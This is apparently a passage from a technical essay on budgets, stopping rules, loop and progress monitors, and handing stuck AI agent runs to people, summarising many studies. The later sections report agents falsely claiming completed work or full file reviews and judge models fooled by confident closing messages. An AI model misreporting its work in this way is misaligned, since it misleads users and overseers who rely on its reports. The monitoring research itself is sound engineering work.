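Averages are a poor basis for a limit. Ye and Tan gave a model logic puzzles with a 30-second timeout and no extended reasoning. They report an average time of 6.9 seconds, but 26% of the attempts timed out. The average presumably excludes those attempts, since they alone would add 7.8 seconds to it.

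Ye and Tan also measured how limits affect success on 70 programming problems. A pair of agents had either up to three rounds of writing and review with a budget of 50,000 tokens, or up to six rounds with no token limit. The tighter limits reduced average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, while the number of solved problems fell from 42 to 37. The fall wasn't statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of that size.

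The experiment doesn't show how much of the saving came from the limits themselves. The agents with tighter limits also received messages about their remaining budget, which may have encouraged them to finish sooner. Their average use was far below the 50,000-token budget, so that budget probably ended very few runs.

### Stopping without leaving an action half done

The safest time to stop is between actions. Strands Agents checks its limits at the start of each turn, so any tools the model has already requested finish before the run stops. The history then contains a result for every tool request, and the agent can resume from it later.

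Stopping between actions may still leave a task in a bad state, for example if the agent has renamed a function in three files out of five. A program can reserve part of the allowance for cleanup. With a limit of 50 turns, it might refuse new work after turn 45 and tell the model to complete or undo its current change. Constrained decoding similarly reserves tokens to close a JSON document within its token limit, but there the software knows exactly how many tokens the ending needs. An agent may fail to clean up in five turns, and the run must still end at turn 50.

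A better arrangement makes unfinished work harmless. The agent can edit a separate copy of the code, and the program can replace the original with the copy in a single operation once the tests pass. If a limit ends the run before then, the user loses some work but still has the original.

The program should also save partial results. In LangGraph, reaching the step limit raises an error, and the caller doesn't automatically get back what the agent has produced so far. The forum answer recommends ending the run through a limit on model calls, or saving the state after every step so the program can recover it. A newer version of OpenAI's *Running agents* advises developers to resume an interrupted run from its saved state instead of starting a new turn. This keeps the turn counts and history consistent, whereas a fresh start might repeat actions the agent has already taken.

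Payments and messages are harder to stop safely, because ending the agent's program doesn't cancel a request that has already reached another company's server. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show how this can break a budget even when every division of it is correct:

1. A parent agent has permission to make two payments and gives one permission to each of two workers, A and B.
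2. B makes its payment.
3. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost.
4. After a timeout, the program assumes that A has failed and returns A's permission to the parent.
5. B receives that permission and makes another payment.
6. A's original payment goes through, so the agents have made three payments with permission for two.

A payment that times out may still have gone through, so Zhu and Wang's program keeps its cost reserved until the payment service confirms that it went through or proves that it didn't. If neither answer ever comes, the program permanently writes off that part of the budget. This can make unspent money unavailable to the agents, but it keeps spending within the cap. *Agent libOS* similarly charges the maximum cost if a call may have started and its actual cost remains unknown.

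Each request also carries an identifier that stays the same if the agent resends the request. A payment service that checks these identifiers can then recognise the repeat and avoid paying twice. Zhu and Wang tested their method by crashing programs at awkward moments and by repeating, delaying and losing messages. No test exceeded the budget, but they haven't tried the method in a deployed system.

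## Detecting a run without progress and handing it to a person

An agent with a limit of 50 turns may use all 50 on an impossible task. A monitor, which checks the run in progress, might detect by turn 8 that nothing is changing and end the run there. But most monitors can't guarantee that a run will end, because a useless run may never trigger them, so the program still needs a hard limit.

*RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent that processes DNA data. Its model tended to repeat a tool call when it should have finished. When the program detected this, it added an instruction for the model to write its summary. It did this 14 times in the recorded runs, and the loop stopped in 12 cases. In the other two, the loop continued until it hit the limit on calls.

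### Signs of a stuck run

The simplest monitors check for repeated text, like the test that flags a 30-token string once it has appeared 20 times. They use almost no compute, but they miss loops in which the wording changes, such as the Gemma runs that kept proposing and rejecting new episode titles.

Tool calls are often easier to compare, because they have a fixed format. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) explains how the coding agent OpenDev does this:

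1. The program turns each tool's name and arguments into a short fingerprint and keeps the last 20.
2. If a fingerprint appears three times, the program skips the call and adds a warning to the history.
3. If it appears again after the warning, the program pauses and asks the user whether to allow the call or break the loop.

The program pauses because a model can ignore a warning but can't act during a pause. However, the check doesn't take into account what the calls return, so an agent that repeatedly edits a file and runs the tests would trigger it at the third test run, even if every edit fixed something.

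*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as a repeat only if the call, its arguments and its result all match an earlier step. Across six Qwen3 and Gemini models working with summarised histories, 59.5% of runs with a repeat failed, compared with 33.4% of the others. A repeat is therefore a warning sign, but a poor reason to end a run at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 52% of its runs with a repeat, and stopping at the first repeat would have lost those successes. The agent OpenHands waits until the same action has returned the same result four times in a row before stopping, but an agent that alternates between two useless calls would never meet that condition.

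Summaries make a model more likely to repeat tool calls because they remove the record of earlier ones. When Chen and colleagues deleted the latest call and its result from the history, Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when they left both in. A monitor can avoid this problem by keeping its own log outside the model's history.

Blocking repeated calls does little to help the agent succeed. When a blocker returned the earlier result instead of running the call again, Qwen3-8B still proposed repeated calls in 71% of tasks, and its success rate stayed at about 25%. Training the model against its own loops cut the share of looping runs from 57.3% to 6.1% and the average run from 15 steps to 4.7, but success barely changed. In this small model, looping seems to be mostly a symptom of not knowing how to continue. The training did raise the success rate of the larger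 Qwen3-32B, from 37.7% to 44.8%.

A stuck agent can also cycle through several calls or vary them slightly. In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) looked for useless cycles in 1,575 runs of a stock-market agent, 57 of which contained one.

| Check | Useless cycles found | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequences of calls | 88% | 30% |
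| Outputs with similar meaning | 91% | 16% |
| Similar outputs, checked only after a repeated sequence | 86% | 62% |

Comparing meanings caused many false alarms because the software rated the price histories of different companies as similar. The combined check missed eight cycles and raised about 30 false alarms, using the best settings the researchers found on these same runs. *CANDID* (2026) also uses two stages. A rule that needs little compute compares each proposed action with recent ones, and a model must then confirm that the run is stagnant before the program tries to redirect it.

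If the program can count the remaining work, it can track that number instead of the agent's actions. Suppose an agent starts with 10 failing tests, and the program ends the run after five rounds in a row without a new lowest count. The lowest count can fall at most 10 times, and each fall must come within five rounds of the last, so the run takes at most 50 rounds. Unlike the other monitors, this one gives a hard bound, provided each round ends. But it would stop an agent that needs six rounds of redesign before any more tests pass, and it would miss one that lowers the count by deleting tests.

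Most tasks have no such count, so some frameworks use a model to judge whether the work is advancing. Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework describes a manager model that fills in a progress ledger after every round, recording whether the agents have met the request, are in a loop or are making progress. If too many rounds in a row show no progress, the program resets and makes a new plan. The documentation's example also limits the number of rounds to 10 and the number of resets to two, so the run doesn't depend on the ledger to end.

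Models are unreliable at this kind of reporting. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had customer-service agents label each message with the stage the task had reached. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right label more than 90% of the time before they had changed anything, but less than 12% of the time in the middle of a task. GPT-6 Astra was always right in the middle of a task once the researchers removed a formatting problem, but it recognised only 48% of finished tasks as finished. A loop that relied on GPT-6 Astra's labels to decide when to stop would often continue after the task was finished.

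For agents that start other agents, the warning sign is a rising number of new agents per agent. The program should measure this by dividing the size of each generation by the size of the one before. If successive depths contain 1, 3, 9 and 27 agents, each generation is three times as large as the last. Dividing the number of agents started by the total would not reveal this growth. Every agent except the first has a parent, so a tree of N agents always gives (N − 1)/N (39/40 in this example), whether it is dying out or growing rapidly. The program should wait until a generation has finished before counting the agents it started, which delays the alarm. The check also misses a chain in which each agent starts one replacement, because the ratio between generations never rises above 1.

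### Stopping when drafts barely change

In some loops, a writer model repeatedly revises its answer after comments from a critic model. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tests whether such a loop can stop when the meaning of the drafts no longer changes. Software converts each draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two drafts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it is zero when the embeddings point the same way. The loop stops when the distance between consecutive drafts is below 0.06 twice in a row.

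One question was whether cypress and Ajuga are both genera. The distance between successive drafts fell from 0.144 to 0.027 to 0.007, so the loop stopped after four rounds instead of the maximum of six.

Shrivastava used 60 test questions from HotpotQA, each requiring facts from more than one text. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote, criticised and scored the answers. It produced all six drafts for each question once, and Shrivastava then worked out at which draft each rule would have stopped.

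| When the loop stops | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one draft | 1.0 | 86% fewer | +0.030 |
| After three drafts | 3.0 | 53% fewer | +0.001 |
| After two small changes in a row | 3.9 | 38% fewer | −0.004 |
| Full rule, which also scores every draft | 2.4 | 129% more | −0.004 |
| At the best draft, which the program can't know in advance | 2.7 | 170% more | +0.115 |

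The quality score runs from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.670 after six rounds. Stopping on small changes saved tokens with no detectable loss of quality, as Shrivastava concludes, but a plain limit of three rounds saved more, and the first draft scored highest of the practical choices. Waiting for the critic's approval saved no tokens, because the critic never approved a draft early. HotpotQA answers are short and leave little to revise, as Shrivastava acknowledges. Stopping on small changes might do better on long documents, where the number of useful rounds varies more.

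The paper also proves that the loop always ends within the maximum number of rounds, whatever the drafts contain. The proof uses only the round counter and a cap that no setting can turn off. The distance rule can't replace the cap, because a writer that alternates between two very different answers would never produce two small changes in a row.

An earlier version of the project included the stronger claim that each revision is a contraction, meaning that revising any two drafts brings them closer together by at least a fixed factor. This would force the drafts to converge. Shrivastava withdrew the claim for lack of evidence and tested a weaker conjecture, that the distance between successive drafts doesn't rise on average. The data supported this conjecture. The distance fell by about 0.009 per round on average, though it fell steadily in only about 5% of runs. Even steadily shrinking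 changes wouldn't prove that the drafts converge, because such changes can add up to an infinite distance, as the terms of the harmonic series do.

### False alarms and delay

A monitor that checks every step has many chances to be wrong. Suppose it raises a false alarm at 1% of steps, independently, and the program stops at the first alarm. The program would then wrongly stop 63% of healthy runs within 100 steps. To keep this below 5%, the monitor could raise a false alarm at no more than about one step in 2,000.

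Real monitors have this problem too. *Who Drifted* (2026) examined a common statistical test for changes in AI evaluation systems. When the test ran repeatedly without correction, it raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

Requiring several alarms in a row before stopping a run means far fewer runs are stopped by mistake, if the monitor's errors are independent. It also delays stopping runs that really are stuck, by an amount that depends on how often the monitor detects a stuck step.

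| Alarms needed in a row | Healthy 100-step runs stopped | Average delay if it recognises 80% of stuck steps | If it recognises 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1.3 steps | 2 steps |
| 2 | 1% | 2.8 steps | 6 steps |
| 3 | 0.01% | 4.8 steps | 14 steps |

For most agents, saving nearly all the healthy runs is worth a few extra steps. But false alarms tend to come in groups. For example, an agent that checks every minute whether a long job has finished looks stuck at each check. If the monitor still raises a false alarm at 1% of steps, but half of those alarms are immediately followed by another, requiring two alarms in a row stops about 22% of healthy runs, instead of the 1% it would stop if false alarms were independent.

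*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) controls the error rate over a whole run without assuming that the steps are independent. The method uses a verifier, which is a model that scores each step, and a set of past runs whose outcomes are known. After each new step, it estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. The alarm threshold is set above the highest value this ratio reached in nearly all of the successful past runs. A run triggers an alarm only if its own highest ratio passes the threshold, so the error rate stays controlled however long the run is.

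With 59 successful past runs, the method can set a threshold that stops at most 5% of successful runs, with 95% confidence. This guarantee holds only if new runs come from the same mix of tasks, and it doesn't cover how many failing runs the method catches. On one dataset, stopping runs early this way kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much it matters to lose a successful run.

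### When an agent wrongly reports that it is done

Many loops end when the agent reports that it has finished, and a false report ends them too early. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 1,730 failed customer-service runs by models from eight families. The agent wrongly reported success in 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result. Advani suggests that independent checking may explain the difference, although one setting with such checking isn't enough to establish this.

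Newer models also misreport their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files that fitted in their context windows. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 53% of these incomplete runs it falsely claimed a full review, and in another 27% it didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

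Having another model read the run's record may not help. Advani tried five models from 2024 and 2025 as judges, and the best did only slightly better than chance at telling false successes from real ones in the customer-service runs. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did much better, though it needs labelled examples from the same kind of work.

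Judges can do better if they examine the result itself. In the robot-control tests of *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code claimed completion in 82% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 71%. A fresh judge that saw only the final camera images recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's, although the agents had received the same images.

Automated tests are a good check for code, but they cover only the cases their authors thought of. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to create the same indexes for every version of a database table. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete", but its code skipped the indexes whenever a table already had a certain kind of key.

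The opposite error keeps a run going after the work is done. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found this in tests of models that control an agent moving through a space. In 201 of the 399 attempts where InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal, it never reported success and mostly kept moving around. A separate program that checks whether the goal has been reached can end such a run at once.

### Handing over to a person

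If the program accepts only verified work, an agent that can't do the task will keep failing the check until it hits a limit. Handing the run to a person is a third outcome, beside finishing and stopping. It also makes false alarms cheaper, because a wrong alarm costs someone a few minutes instead of the whole run. Sensible triggers include:

- an alarm that persists after the program has warned the model
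- a claim of completion that repeatedly fails the program's check
- missing information, passwords or permission that the agent can't properly obtain itself
- an allowance that is nearly used up.

Agents can also ask for help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 user interruptions in Claude Code. When the agent stopped to consult the user, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 12% of stops were for missing credentials or access. Users made 17% of their interruptions because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

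Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents know when to ask for help, using 300 database and programming tasks. Each task had several gaps or contradictions that the agent could resolve only by asking. With all the information supplied, four models from early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved 5% to 39%. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, asked about 61% of the gaps, while GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14%. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 10%. Ordinary tasks are more forgiving, because the researchers made guessing useless in theirs, but a program still can't rely on the agent to know when it needs help.

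The person taking over needs to know what the agent has done and why it stopped. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends passing on partial results, the reason for the failure, suggested ways to recover, and a saved state from which the run can resume. Since agents often misreport their work, the program should use its own log to report which calls ran, which tests still fail, which payments or messages went out, and how much of the budget remains. It can include the agent's explanation alongside these facts. In Microsoft's framework, a person who reviews a stalled run sees the proposed new plan, the progress ledger, and a note that the run stalled. They can approve or revise the plan, and the run continues from its last saved state.

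The wait for a person's answer may also never end. It uses no tokens, but it can tie up a reserved budget or leave a change half done. The blog post *what happens when nobody approves the agent* (2026) presents a sample program that allows five seconds for each request and at most five attempts, or about 25 seconds in all. That is long enough if someone is at the keyboard, but too short if the run gets stuck overnight.

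For longer waits, Amazon's cloud service AWS suggests notifying a second reviewer, escalating to management or falling back on a safe default, usually blocking the action. An example in Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* cancels a risky action if the reviewer rejects it or doesn't answer in time. A missing answer should never count as approval, because the program requests a review when there is reason to doubt the agent.

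The number of handovers needs a limit too, and a reply shouldn't reset the turn count unless the person deliberately raises the turn limit. With at most three questions per run, two reviewers for each question and 30 minutes for each reviewer to answer, the agent waits at most three hours.
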